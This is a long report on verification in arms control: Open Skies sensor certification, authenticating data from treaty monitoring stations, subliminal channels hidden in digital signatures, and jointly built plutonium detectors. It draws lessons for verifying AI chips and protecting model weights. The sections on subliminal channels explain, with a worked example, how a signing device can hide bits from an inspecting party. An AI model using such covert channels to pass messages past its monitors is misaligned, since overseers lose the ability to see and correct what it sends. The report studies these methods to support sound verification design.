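The members also agreed on how to handle the data from each mission. After landing, the two sides seal the storage devices and send them to a processing station. There, with inspectors and experts from both sides present, the operators convert the raw data into images in an agreed format and copy them. They check that the copies match, erase the raw data and check that the erasure worked. The erasure presumably prevents either side from later extracting more from the raw data than the agreed images show.

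Spitzer considers the resulting images authentic enough for states to use as evidence in disputes with each other. He contrasts them with commercial satellite images, which a single company transmits and processes without outside checks. The evidence about the software was weaker. The owner had to document the program for all members, but inspectors need more than documents to establish that the program on the aircraft is the one described.

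Russia presented the first digital system in 2013. A small Moscow company had built it from 40 cameras with consumer chips and lenses, and software could join their pictures into one. The system photographed a strip less than three kilometres wide from about 1,100 metres, and some 12 kilometres wide from about 6,600 metres. The US government took eight months to sign the approval, which Spitzer attributes to American agencies that were suspicious of how much information the camera could gather. They lost to officials who argued that a resolution of 30 centimetres was the same on a digital sensor as on film, and the system flew its first mission in July 2014.

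### What the critics feared

The dispute resumed when Russia asked to put digital cameras on its larger Tu-154 jet. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* quotes two officers who testified to Congress in early 2016. Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, was concerned about what other nations could learn about American critical infrastructure. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence". In a letter to President Obama quoted by VICE News, congressional committee chairmen went further and accused Russia of using the flights to expand its espionage.

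The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the limit was 30 centimetres for film and digital cameras alike, so Russia had gained no extra detail. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) notes that anyone could already buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres. Senior American officers also disagreed among themselves. The Federation of American Scientists quotes testimony that the flights gave Russia information of "only incremental value" beyond its other sources.

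These arguments were partly about different things, because certification measured only the smallest object a camera could show, not how much more an analyst could learn from colour or from images a computer could process directly. Some digital cameras also recorded near-infrared light, which can expose vehicles hidden under cut branches because dying vegetation reflects it differently from living vegetation. Spitzer accepts that colour and digital access gave the images extra value.

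But every member could have had the same benefit. The US government wanted to replace its film cameras, which the American official Rose Gottemoeller called "no longer adequate" at a review conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. It was slow to do so, awarding the contract only in February 2016, and in 2019 Spitzer expected certification in late 2020 or early 2021. Russia won approval for the Tu-154's cameras in mid-2016 and, according to Defense One (2017), first used its new equipment over the United States in April 2017. The American disadvantage came at least as much from slow procurement as from any flaw in the inspections.

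### Thirteen days in September 2018

Russia next presented the Tu-214ON, a new long-range jet. Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018) reports that the first stage of certification ran from 21 to 29 May 2018. Inspectors assessed the aircraft, its digital equipment and the ground processing system, and joined four demonstration flights. For the final stage, from 2 to 11 September, 72 experts from 23 countries came to Russia. According to a Russian official cited in UAWire's *US disallows Russia to use new Tu-214 for Open Skies observation flights*, 22 delegations concluded from the test images that the camera stayed within the resolution limit in all four of its height settings.

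On 11 September the American delegation refused to sign. Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, notes that no other delegation refused and that certification required unanimity. Members had already approved the camera in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. Sergei Ryzhkov, who ran Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, complained that the Americans had given no reason beyond "direct instructions from Washington", and called the refusal a breach of the treaty. A week later Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. She did not say what it had asked them or why it had not consulted them earlier.

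Congress also applied pressure. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) describes a defence law, signed that August, that banned spending on certifying the Tu-214ON in the financial year starting on 1 October. The ban would lift only if the administration certified, among other things, that approval would not harm national security and that Russia was otherwise keeping to the treaty. The War Zone suspected that the provision was really meant to make the treaty unworkable.

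The administration then changed its mind and told the other members by 19 September that it would approve the aircraft. Reif reports that the administration signed on 24 September, a week before the new financial year, while Spitzer gives the date as 26 September. A State Department official said an extensive review had confirmed that the aircraft and its sensor met every requirement.

A dispute over access stopped all treaty flights in 2018, so the approved aircraft made none that year. Russia had recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. It then treated Abkhazia's border as the border of a non-member and kept flights ten kilometres away from it. Georgia regarded this as a violation, and from 2012 it refused to let Russia fly over Georgian territory.

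### Two withdrawals

The United States also complained that in 2014 Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. Russia claimed that one flight of that length could still photograph up to 98% of the territory. Spitzer thinks this is possible only in rare conditions, with a wide-angle camera at an altitude of ten kilometres and almost no cloud, but that in good weather one flight should cover most of the known military sites. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and closing some airfields to overnight stops, and Russia closed three of its airfields to American flights.

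Defense One (2019) reported that the Trump administration was considering withdrawing from the treaty, citing the Kaliningrad limits and occasional Russian delays in permitting flights. President Trump announced the decision to withdraw on 21 May 2020. The Washington Times (2020) quotes the Democratic chairmen of two House committees, who objected that the treaty had provided intelligence that allies could share. The American withdrawal took effect that November, and Russia left in December 2021. Janes' *Russia to retrofit and rerole Open Skies aircraft* describes Russia's decision to refit its two Tu-214ONs for other work.

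The treaty has no expiry date, and 32 of its 34 members remained after the two withdrawals. But the NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another and had concentrated their flights on Russia and Belarus, so Russia's departure removed most of their reason to fly. By 2026, the treaty had not given Western states access to Russian airspace for nearly five years.

### Did certification fail, or did politics?

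Most of the evidence suggests that the disputes were political. The complaints that led to the American withdrawal were mainly about where and when aircraft could fly. Critics of digital cameras objected to what Russia could learn with approved equipment, but did not claim to have found a hidden sensor or a doctored image. Members had completed 1,000 observation flights by September 2013, according to a State Department announcement reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States eventually signed both Russian certifications it had delayed.

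The argument against certification is based on those delays. Every participating state had to agree, so any government could use a technical inspection to reopen a political argument. The United States held up approval for eight months in one case and 13 days in the other, then accepted both times that the equipment met the rules. The delays were partly due to the rules themselves, because a limit on sharpness written for film could not settle whether colour and computer analysis gave a rival too much information.

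Political disputes explain the withdrawals better than flaws in certification do, because even a perfect certification system would not have lifted Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad or settled the dispute over Georgia's borders. The unanimity rule would be a more serious weakness for equipment that changes often. Russia needed approval for a new camera or aircraft only every few years, but an AI chip may need several firmware updates a year, and each would give both governments another chance to refuse.

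## How can a sensor on a rival's soil prove its data without smuggling out secrets?

The 1990 rules for measuring nuclear tests let the monitoring country's staff stay with their instruments, but a complete test ban would need seismometers that ran unattended for years in the monitored country. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s working out how both sides could trust what such a station sent.

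The station's readings would travel over lines that the host controlled. A host that had carried out a secret test could replace the record of the explosion with a quiet one, so the monitor needed proof that nobody had altered the data. The host feared that the monitor would use the station for spying, and therefore wanted to read everything it sent. Desmedt (1988) raised this concern in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*.

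### From encryption to shared signatures

Encryption lets the monitor check that the data came from the station. The station adds to each record a pattern the monitor expects, then encrypts the two together with a secret key that only it and the monitor know. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit record followed by 16 zeros. If the host substitutes a message of its own, that message has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

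But the host can't read the encrypted message, so it can't tell whether secrets are hidden in it. If the host had the key in advance, it could read the message, but it could also forge one. If the monitor handed over each key just after the message was sent, the host would discover any spying too late to stop it. Simmons notes that this risk might be unacceptable for a long message.

The station could instead send its readings unencrypted and attach a short code, calculated from the readings and the secret key. The host can read the seismic data, but it can't check the code, which might hide a few bits of other information. The code also wouldn't prove a violation to a third government, because the monitor has the same key as the station and could attach a correct code to an invented record of an explosion.

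Public-key signatures, which chip makers use for firmware, remove most of these difficulties. The station holds the private signing key, and the host or anyone else can check a record with the public key. The host can check each record before letting it leave the country, but can't forge one. In *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, Omura describes Simmons's design as a seismometer with a tamper-proof module that signs each block of data. The data would go to both countries and perhaps to the United Nations.

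If the monitor made the module, it may have kept a copy of the private key and could use it to sign fake data showing an explosion that never happened. A host that really had carried out a test could then accuse the monitor of faking the data.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposes chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Suppose a station contains one signing module from the monitor, one from the host and one from a neutral country, and a record counts only if it has all three signatures. The monitor can't fake a record of an explosion because it lacks two of the keys. The host would find it hard to disown a record that its own module signed. Even if it published its key so that it could claim anyone had forged its signature, the record would still have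 the neutral country's signature. Simmons claimed that nobody could forge a record undetectably unless all the parties colluded, and that outside arbiters could also be convinced that a record was authentic.

He called the result "a complete technical solution", but he had assumed that the sensor was trustworthy and considered only what might happen to its data. If the host wraps the seismometer in something soft, all three modules will sign the muffled readings. A signature also doesn't show when the station made a record, so a host could replay old, quiet readings during a test. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk 2015) includes the time of collection among the things that authentication has to establish. The Sandia sensors described in *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz 2019) guard against replay by numbering their messages consecutively. They also sign the data at the source, inside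 an enclosure that destroys the private key if it detects tampering.

### Hidden bits in a valid signature

In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were in a field of 1,000 silos (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). Messages about the missiles had to carry signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. As the host, the United States would have the monitor's cryptography operating inside its missile field.

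ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells Simmons's account and adds that trucks would have kept moving missiles and dummies between silos. Each silo would have had a sealed unit containing a sensor and a cryptographic module built by the Soviet Union. These details are uncertain because the blogger says he does not understand the flaw Simmons found, and a reader disputed his description of the treaty limits.

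Simmons saw that a signature could carry hidden data as well as prove where a message came from. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos. If the Soviet modules could hide ten bits in their signatures, the Soviet Union could learn which silos to aim at, while the Americans would see only valid signatures on the agreed answers. ScienceBlogs reports that the National Security Agency accepted that the attack was possible in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and that the United States dropped the scheme because of its cost.

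Simmons (1984), *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, named this a subliminal channel and explained it with a story. Two prisoners may send each other messages as long as the warden can read them, and the warden lets them authenticate the messages. They write about harmless things and hide their real message in the part that is supposed to prove who wrote it.

A station can hide a few bits in a valid signature by trial and error. Many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into every signature, so the same record has an enormous number of valid signatures. Suppose a station is rigged to send the monitor the hidden bits 101. It picks a random number, signs the record and checks the last three bits of the signature. If they are not 101, it discards the signature and tries again with another random number. The eight possible endings are about equally likely, so this takes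 eight tries on average. The station then sends the signature that ends in 101, which is as valid as any of the others.

For k hidden bits, the expected number of tries is 2 to the power k:

| Hidden bits per signature | Expected number of tries |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

A modern processor can easily hide ten bits in a signature, though hiding forty is impractical. A station that signed one record a minute and hid ten bits in each signature would send out 14,400 hidden bits a day. If the station first encrypted those bits with a key known only to the monitor, they would look as random as the endings of ordinary signatures.

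Simmons also found a way to hide far more without any trial and error. He used a signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, which works with remainders. With very small numbers, the signer calculates

x = remainder of 5^r divided by 23

and then finds a y for which m and ux + ry leave the same remainder when divided by 22. Here m is the message, u is the private key, and r should be random. The signature consists of x and y.

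Suppose the message is 10 and the private key is 7. Instead of choosing r at random, the station sets it to 13, the secret it wants to send. This gives x = 21 and y = 3, and anyone with the public key will find the signature valid. The monitor also knows the private key, so it can recover 13 as the only r below 22 for which 7 × 21 + 3r leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 22.

In a real system these numbers have hundreds of digits, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Reading the hidden message requires the private key, so the reader can also forge signatures. In *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*, Simmons treated this as a serious weakness of the early schemes and proposed a scheme without it. This weakness would hardly matter to a monitor that had built the signing module itself.

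The damage from a leak depends on the size of the secret. Ten bits are enough to locate a silo. Leaking a typical 256-bit signing key would take 26 signatures at ten bits each. The weights of a large AI model can run to hundreds of gigabytes, which is too much to leak ten bits at a time, but the keys that protect them would be small enough.

### Taking the choice away from the signer

The hidden channel exists because the signer can choose the random number used in each signature, so one remedy is to remove that choice. In a deterministic signature scheme, the device calculates the number from the message and its private key by a fixed rule, so an honest device always produces the same signature for the same record.

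This is weaker than it sounds because the host can't check the rule without the private key. A dishonest module could follow the rule whenever the host tests it with repeated records, and choose its own numbers the rest of the time. The host gets a firmer guarantee from schemes in which each message has exactly one valid signature, because a valid signature is then the only one the station could have sent. RSA, an older public-key method, has this property when the parties fix the format of the message in advance.

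The other remedy is to let the host supply part of the randomness. Desmedt cast the host as an "active warden", who takes part in making each signature as well as reading it. In his scheme:

1. The station picks a number and, without yet revealing it, sends the host a commitment to it along with the record.
2. The host picks a random number of its own and sends it to the station.
3. The station multiplies the two together, uses the result in the signature, and reveals its original number.
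4. The host checks the station's commitment and the signature, and only then passes the record on.

The station can't control the result because it must commit to its own number before seeing the host's, and the host can't forge a signature because it never learns the private key. The monitor relies on the host only to block hidden messages, which the host wants to do anyway.

Desmedt admitted that this version was less practical than his companion system for authentication alone. In that system, the monitor questions the station about each message, and the host disguises both the questions and the answers. But the proof expires once the monitor has checked it, so it would be of little use for showing other countries evidence of a violation.

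He also found that some leaks remained. A station can stop halfway through, which sends one bit, although the host will notice. It can also hide a little information in its public key when it first publishes the key. Neither remedy covers the physical signal, so a station could send information by slightly varying the timing of its transmissions. It could also hide information in its readings, since the last digits of a seismic measurement are mostly noise and a host without its own seismometer beside the monitor's has nothing to compare them with.

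Simmons declared the data problem solved, and in the same year Desmedt wrote that it had remained open until then because of the subliminal channel. The two claims can be reconciled because Simmons's 1988 solution was aimed at forged, altered and replayed data, and a genuine record can still carry a secret.

### How the test ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not come into force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs its monitoring network. Stations around the world record vibrations in the ground and the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material. According to CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the treaty requires the organisation to work in the least intrusive way it can and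 to ask only for the data it needs.

Sandia had been preparing for such a network. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a signing module, built around the US government's Digital Signature Standard, for bilateral and multilateral treaties. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos advised signing both the data from the network's stations and the commands sent to them. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a demonstration in which engineers signed messages at an automatic sampler for airborne radioactivity, checked them at a data centre and replaced the sampler's keys by remote command.

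Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network authenticated its data. Each station keeps its equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intruders, and sends the switch's state with its data. A security token, a small device made to hold keys, generates a private key and a matching public key. The public key goes through the organisation's secure portal to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the key to the station.

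The station attaches a signature to each frame of data. The international data centre in Vienna and the members' own national centres fetch the certificates and check the signatures. If a signature fails, the international centre doesn't use that data to detect events. A published list shows which certificates are no longer valid. Stations, in turn, should accept a command to recalibrate a sensor or change a key only if it carries a valid signature.

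The network signs its data with ECDSA, which, like the related ElGamal scheme, uses a new random number for each signature. Simmons had already shown that ECDSA's predecessor, the American DSA, allowed a hidden channel, in a paper whose abstract was posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993). A dishonest signing device could therefore hide bits in the network's signatures by trial and error. This matters less for a seismic station than for a silo, because the station has no secrets to send unless someone has hidden another sensor in it.

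### Who holds the keys?

If the private key never leaves the token, neither the host nor the organisation has a copy to misuse. But whoever controls the token can use it to sign false data without knowing the key. Sandia's account does not specify who holds the token. If the host's technicians can open the vault alone, the monitor depends on the intrusion switch and on the token's resistance to tampering.

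Someone must also vouch that a public key belongs to a particular station, because anyone able to issue a false certificate could introduce a false station. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how one international organisation handled this from 1999. The paper doesn't name the organisation and says only that it monitors the environment worldwide. Its sensors measured compounds in the atmosphere and vibrations in the earth and oceans, which would fit the test ban network, but that identification is a guess.

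The organisation first considered threshold cryptography, which splits a private key into shares so that, for example, any three of five participants can sign together but two cannot. Earlier research had found that a small group could cheat in some of these systems. No practical version existed for the Digital Signature Standard, which several member states preferred to RSA because they were worried about exporting encryption, and RSA keys can encrypt messages as well as sign them. This preference led them away from RSA, which can guarantee one signature per message, and towards a standard that leaves room for hidden bits.

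The organisation settled for a human version of the same idea and required several operators to approve a station's certificate before the authority would issue it. Some sensors deep underground or under the sea could not produce a standard certificate request, so people at the site read out the public key while observers watched, and sent it to the key centre in signed messages. The organisation also wanted nobody to be alone with any component that one person could exploit. This took a lot of coordination, with at least six contractors in different countries working on the specifications.

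The arrangement spreads trust less widely than Simmons proposed. Several people approve the key, but a single device then signs the data. Anyone who gains control of that device can produce false records with valid signatures until the others notice.

The network also has a defence that doesn't depend on cryptography. Analysts watch each station for sudden changes in its background readings and compare its signals with those from other stations. A host that took over one station on its own soil could not erase the traces of an explosion large enough to register in several countries.

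## Has equipment designed by both sides ever satisfied both?

In most of the cases so far, one side designed a device and the other side examined it, filtered its signals or checked its messages. In two projects, both sides designed the device together. American and Russian weapons laboratories spent most of the 2000s on a plutonium detector called the AVNG, and in 2007 Britain and Norway started on a simpler one. Both devices gave correct results in demonstrations, and both hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked. The monitors were partly satisfied, but they did not take the device apart in either demonstration to check that it matched the agreed design. No treaty has relied on either device.

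### Plutonium that inspectors could not measure openly

The AVNG grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, a project of Russia, the United States and the IAEA that ran from 1996 to 2002. An IAEA press release (2001) describes the aim as a new system for verifying weapon material that the two countries had released from their defence programmes. Shea adds in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two countries wanted to be able to submit the material while its form was still classified, under irreversible and indefinite monitoring.

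*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains that the IAEA's usual plutonium instruments would have revealed classified information. Inspectors normally test a detector by selecting some of the stored material, measuring it independently and using it as a reference. They could not have done this with classified material, because the reference measurements would also have revealed secrets.

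American, Russian and IAEA experts began meeting in December 1997. They settled on three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and a mass above some threshold. Plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240, so a low ratio suggests weapons material. By 2001 the experts had still not chosen the mass threshold, and they expected it to differ between stockpiles.

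The Americans built the first prototype and showed it at Los Alamos in June 1999. They mixed several approaches, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a custom microcomputer running as little software as possible, to prompt debate among the experts. Russian visitors saw the second prototype at Los Alamos in August 2000, in the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD). The demonstration was not part of the Trilateral Initiative, although many of the same people took part. MacArthur and colleagues class the FMTTD as "host-driven" because the host designed, built and certified the machine before the monitor could try to authenticate it, and the monitor's opportunity to do so is often very limited.

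Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where the engineers could have diagnosed them. Langner and colleagues suggested letting the host read error codes in private, through a one-way link that would prevent it from sending anything back into the machine. This was a sensible repair, but it would have given the monitor one more component to authenticate.

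### Finding the mass without showing it

The AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) needed two detectors. The first used a germanium crystal to measure gamma-ray energies. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so this detector could show that plutonium was present and estimate the ratio of the two isotopes.

The second detector counted neutrons. Atoms of plutonium-240 sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once, and the number of neutrons arriving together indicates how much plutonium-240 is in the container. Leaving out corrections for other isotopes, the calculation is then:

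total plutonium = plutonium-240 ÷ share of plutonium-240

Suppose the neutrons indicate 231 grams of plutonium-240. The container holds 3,500 grams of plutonium if the gamma rays show that 6.6% of it is plutonium-240, but only about 1,340 grams if the share is 17.2%. The finished AVNG had a threshold of two kilograms, so the first container would pass and the second would fail. The FMTTD had used a threshold of 500 grams because it was publicly known that every American plutonium pit contained at least that much.

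The machine had to store classified readings from both detectors during the calculation. The 2001 specification therefore called for computers without disk drives, programs on memory chips that nobody could rewrite, and classified data only in memory that is erased when it loses power. The operator could control the machine only through simple switches. Every session began with a fixed series of calibration and background measurements, and a security watchdog like the one in the FMTTD cut the power if anyone broke in.

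### One machine with two modes

In secure mode, the AVNG showed only red and green lights. In open mode, used for unclassified plutonium, a screen also displayed the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values. An inspector could compare these with the known properties of a test source, but the comparison was useful only if the machine worked the same way in both modes.

The designers therefore used two computers (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG Authentication Features*). The control computer received signals from sensors on the doors and the container, and determined whether open mode was allowed. The measurement computer analysed the radiation. Data could pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back, so the measurement computer received no signal indicating whether the item was classified.

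This removed the most obvious trigger for a hidden switch. But the measurement computer still received the radiation readings, and the host knew the composition of all the test sources. A dishonest host could have programmed the computer to give correct results for those sources and false ones for everything else. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a monitor could put a test source into such a machine without the host knowing which one it was.

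Langner and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy, an electronic simulator that would imitate the output of a radiation detector. An inspector could use it to test the machine with his own patterns, without needing the host's plutonium. MacArthur and colleagues point out that this would test everything except the detectors.

### Whose machine was it?

According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), all three parties took part in the initial design. The United States paid for the machine, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built it. American designs had put the equipment in shielded boxes, but VNIIEF chose to put it in what was essentially a shielded room and to rely more on software to control access to information.

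*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) describes the collaboration from the American side. In the early years the experts met twice a year. They also held monthly conference calls and exchanged emails on subjects from statistics to engineering details. Their narrow task helped. Both sides assumed from the start that all three attributes needed an information barrier, so the Russians did not have to work out, or explain to the Americans, which measurements would be most damaging if leaked.

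The work still took far too long, in Luke's view. Budgets and policymakers caused some of the delay, and many of the people involved left before the project was finished. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. Shea recalls that elections had changed the leadership in both countries and that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". In 2001 the experts had hoped to install the AVNG at Russia's storage facility for weapon material. VNIIEF did not assemble the complete machine until 2009, seven years after the inspections it was meant for had been dropped.

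Luke concluded that "antagonistic, adversarial parties" could design a measurement system together if they were prepared to do a great deal of work. MacArthur and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the AVNG "explored some of the issues involved with joint development" but was not a true case of it. They thought the two sides should also share as much of the building and testing as possible, and each keep a reference copy. But VNIIEF built the AVNG, and Thron and colleagues describe a single machine, in Sarov, and do not mention an American copy.

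Their judgement is more useful here. An American expert who had helped write the specification knew what the AVNG was supposed to contain. But without a reference copy or a chance to examine the machine on his own, he could not confirm that VNIIEF had followed the drawings.

### Watching from a conference room

In June 2009, American observers went to Sarov for a three-day demonstration. They sat in a conference room in an open part of the site, connected by a telephone line to the secure area where the AVNG and the plutonium were. Russian operators ran the AVNG in front of a video camera each morning, and the Americans watched the recording and questioned Russian experts about it each afternoon.

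The observers therefore had to authenticate the video as well as the detector. At the start of each day, they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it in the recording. They telephoned during the measurements to ask the operators to smile and wave. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next, and asked them to try a calibration with an empty container. These low-tech methods gave good evidence that the recording showed that day's events, but no evidence about what was inside the machine.

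Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, list the test sources. These were the correct answers for the ones the operators measured:

| Source | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
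| "Imitator" containing californium and europium | No | Not applicable | No |

The imitator emitted neutrons and gamma rays of many energies, but not the gamma-ray energies of plutonium. The AVNG showed the correct lights every time. VNIIEF also had a source of exactly two kilograms with a ratio of 0.10, which put it on the borderline for both attributes. Kondratov and colleagues do not list this source among the measurements at the demonstration, so the observers apparently saw only the easier cases.

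On the third day, the operators tested the change from open to secure mode. Containers of unclassified plutonium had grooves in their sides that the AVNG's sensors could detect. The operators measured one of these containers in open mode, filled in its groove so that the machine would treat it as classified, disconnected the screen, closed the doors and measured it again. They then opened the electronics room door in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the power. The computers shut the system down as designed.

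The plutonium for the tests was also Russian. The Mayak plant made the reference sources, and another Russian institute measured their gamma rays, neutrons and heat, then sealed them in containers. American experts checked the data and agreed that it matched the certificates. The Americans relied on Russia's measurements, although inventing three sets of data consistent with the same false composition would have been difficult.

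Thron and colleagues thought the demonstration had increased the observers' confidence, but acknowledged that such methods generally cannot make it absolute. The Americans had paid for the machine and helped to design it, and they knew far more about its design than the Russians had known about the American machine at Los Alamos in 2000. But the Russians had been allowed to walk up to that machine after the measurements, while the Americans, nine years later, were shown a video instead.

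### A box with two lights

Britain and Norway had a different problem because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons and Norway from seeking such help. Any equipment Norwegians might use to inspect British warheads would therefore have to reveal nothing about how to build one.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) calls this the first attempt by a nuclear and a non-nuclear state to work together on such research. Scientists from four Norwegian laboratories met their British counterparts early in 2007. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies verification, acted as an independent observer. The partners wanted an information barrier that was simple, robust and fairly cheap, and they designed one with these parts:

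- A germanium detector outside the box measured gamma rays from the closed container.
- An electronic unit recorded the energies of the gamma rays, and its program checked whether they matched the declared material.
- A green light meant that the material was present, and a red light meant that it was absent or that there was too little of it.

The unit deleted all its data as soon as it had shown the result. It ran on batteries, was light enough to carry, and used standard commercial components in separate modules. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) built one prototype, and two Norwegian institutes built the other to the same design. The two countries came closer to true joint development than the Americans and Russians had, because each had built a working unit of its own and knew what should be inside it.

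The modules were meant to make authentication easier. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then check the one removed. After the measurement, they could check every module except the data processor. The arrangement resembles the random choice among whole copies that MacArthur and colleagues proposed two years later, but it gave the inspectors less protection. The replacement module also came from the host, so a clean result on the old module would be no evidence about the new one unless the inspectors had some reason to think the two were identical.

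### Dismantling a bomb that did not exist

The partners tested the barrier in an exercise based on an invented disarmament treaty. Norway played the "Kingdom of Torland", a nuclear state, and Britain played inspectors from the "Republic of Luvania". They chose these roles to reduce the risk of spreading secrets. Torland had ten "Odin" nuclear bombs left and had invited Luvania to watch it dismantle one. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. The British team made a preparatory visit to the mock weapons complex in Norway in December 2008 and returned for the dismantlement in June 2009.

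Torland supplied everything the inspectors used in the secure area, including their pens and notepads. Its staff made the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors watched. Torland also searched the inspectors with a metal detector and took away their telephones and watches.

The inspectors did get to add their own glitter to the host's seals. They mixed it into an adhesive and put some on each seal, where the flecks settled in a random pattern that the host could not reproduce. They photographed the patterns, took the pictures back to an office outside the secure area and used their own software to compare them with later pictures. The comparison would have revealed a substitute seal, even though the host had supplied the originals.

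But some of the seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors never found a satisfactory way to seal the vehicles. The host, Torland, also had gaps in its security because it did not have enough staff. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have made measurements unsupervised.

The inspectors used the information barrier four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared bomb had passed through every stage of dismantlement, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. The jointly designed equipment therefore satisfied both sides, but only under exercise rules that left out the hardest part. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that the inspectors did not authenticate the host's equipment, and that the teams only pretended to have authenticated and certified it before the exercise.

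Even with better authentication, a working barrier could have shown only that a container held the declared material, not that the material came from a real Odin bomb. The partners called this the initialization problem. Torland could have presented a fake bomb on the first day, and the inspectors would have followed it all the way to the store. Documents about the bomb's history helped a little, but Torland supplied those too.

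### From cobalt to plutonium

Cobalt-60 is easy to identify because it emits gamma rays at two prominent, well-separated energies. Plutonium emits them at many more energies, some so close together that software has to separate them. Recognising cobalt therefore did not show that the barrier could identify plutonium, as it was designed to do.

The partners spent the next few years answering this objection. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they redesigned the analysis to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams, with inspectors from the European nuclear agency Euratom present. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

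The partners also wrote the program in two languages, with the same mathematics in each, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which is fairly easy for people to read but needs a compiler to translate it for the processor. The other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions and needs only a simple translation. The translation step matters because a monitor who has read a program still has to trust whatever translated it.

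By 2015 the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. It did not measure mass, which the AVNG had done six years earlier. The partners described it as a "research tool" and said that several obstacles would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. One was how to interpret a red or green light when nobody outside the host country knew the plutonium's composition. The error rate on known samples offers some guidance, but a warhead in its container may behave differently from a laboratory sample.

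### The host that stopped being helpful

The most serious objection to using the British-Norwegian project as a precedent for rivals is that the two countries are allies, and neither had much reason to cheat the other. In December 2010 they ran another exercise that can test part of this objection, because the host was under orders to be less helpful.

This time Britain played the nuclear state, at an AWE site, and Norway sent the inspectors. The task was only a preparatory visit to a storage building. The organisers told the British team to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The team did not provide plans of the building, would not discuss how the weapon containers were made, and described the site in language that the Norwegians misunderstood. Fire and explosives rules took up time and made it harder for the inspectors to talk to one another.

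The Norwegians left without a clear idea of what the building was for. They could not judge whether the seals or the detector would work on the containers. They also could not rule out that the host might fool the detector, because they knew too little about the room where it would stand. They failed to produce an inspection plan.

The two countries had been working together since 2007 and were still partners in this exercise. The main change was in the host's instructions, and that was enough to prevent the inspectors from planning a reliable measurement. This suggests that the success of 2009 owed a good deal to Torland's cooperation, which the inspectors had called "exemplary". A rival following its ordinary security rules, with no intention of cheating, could be at least as obstructive as the British team was in 2010.

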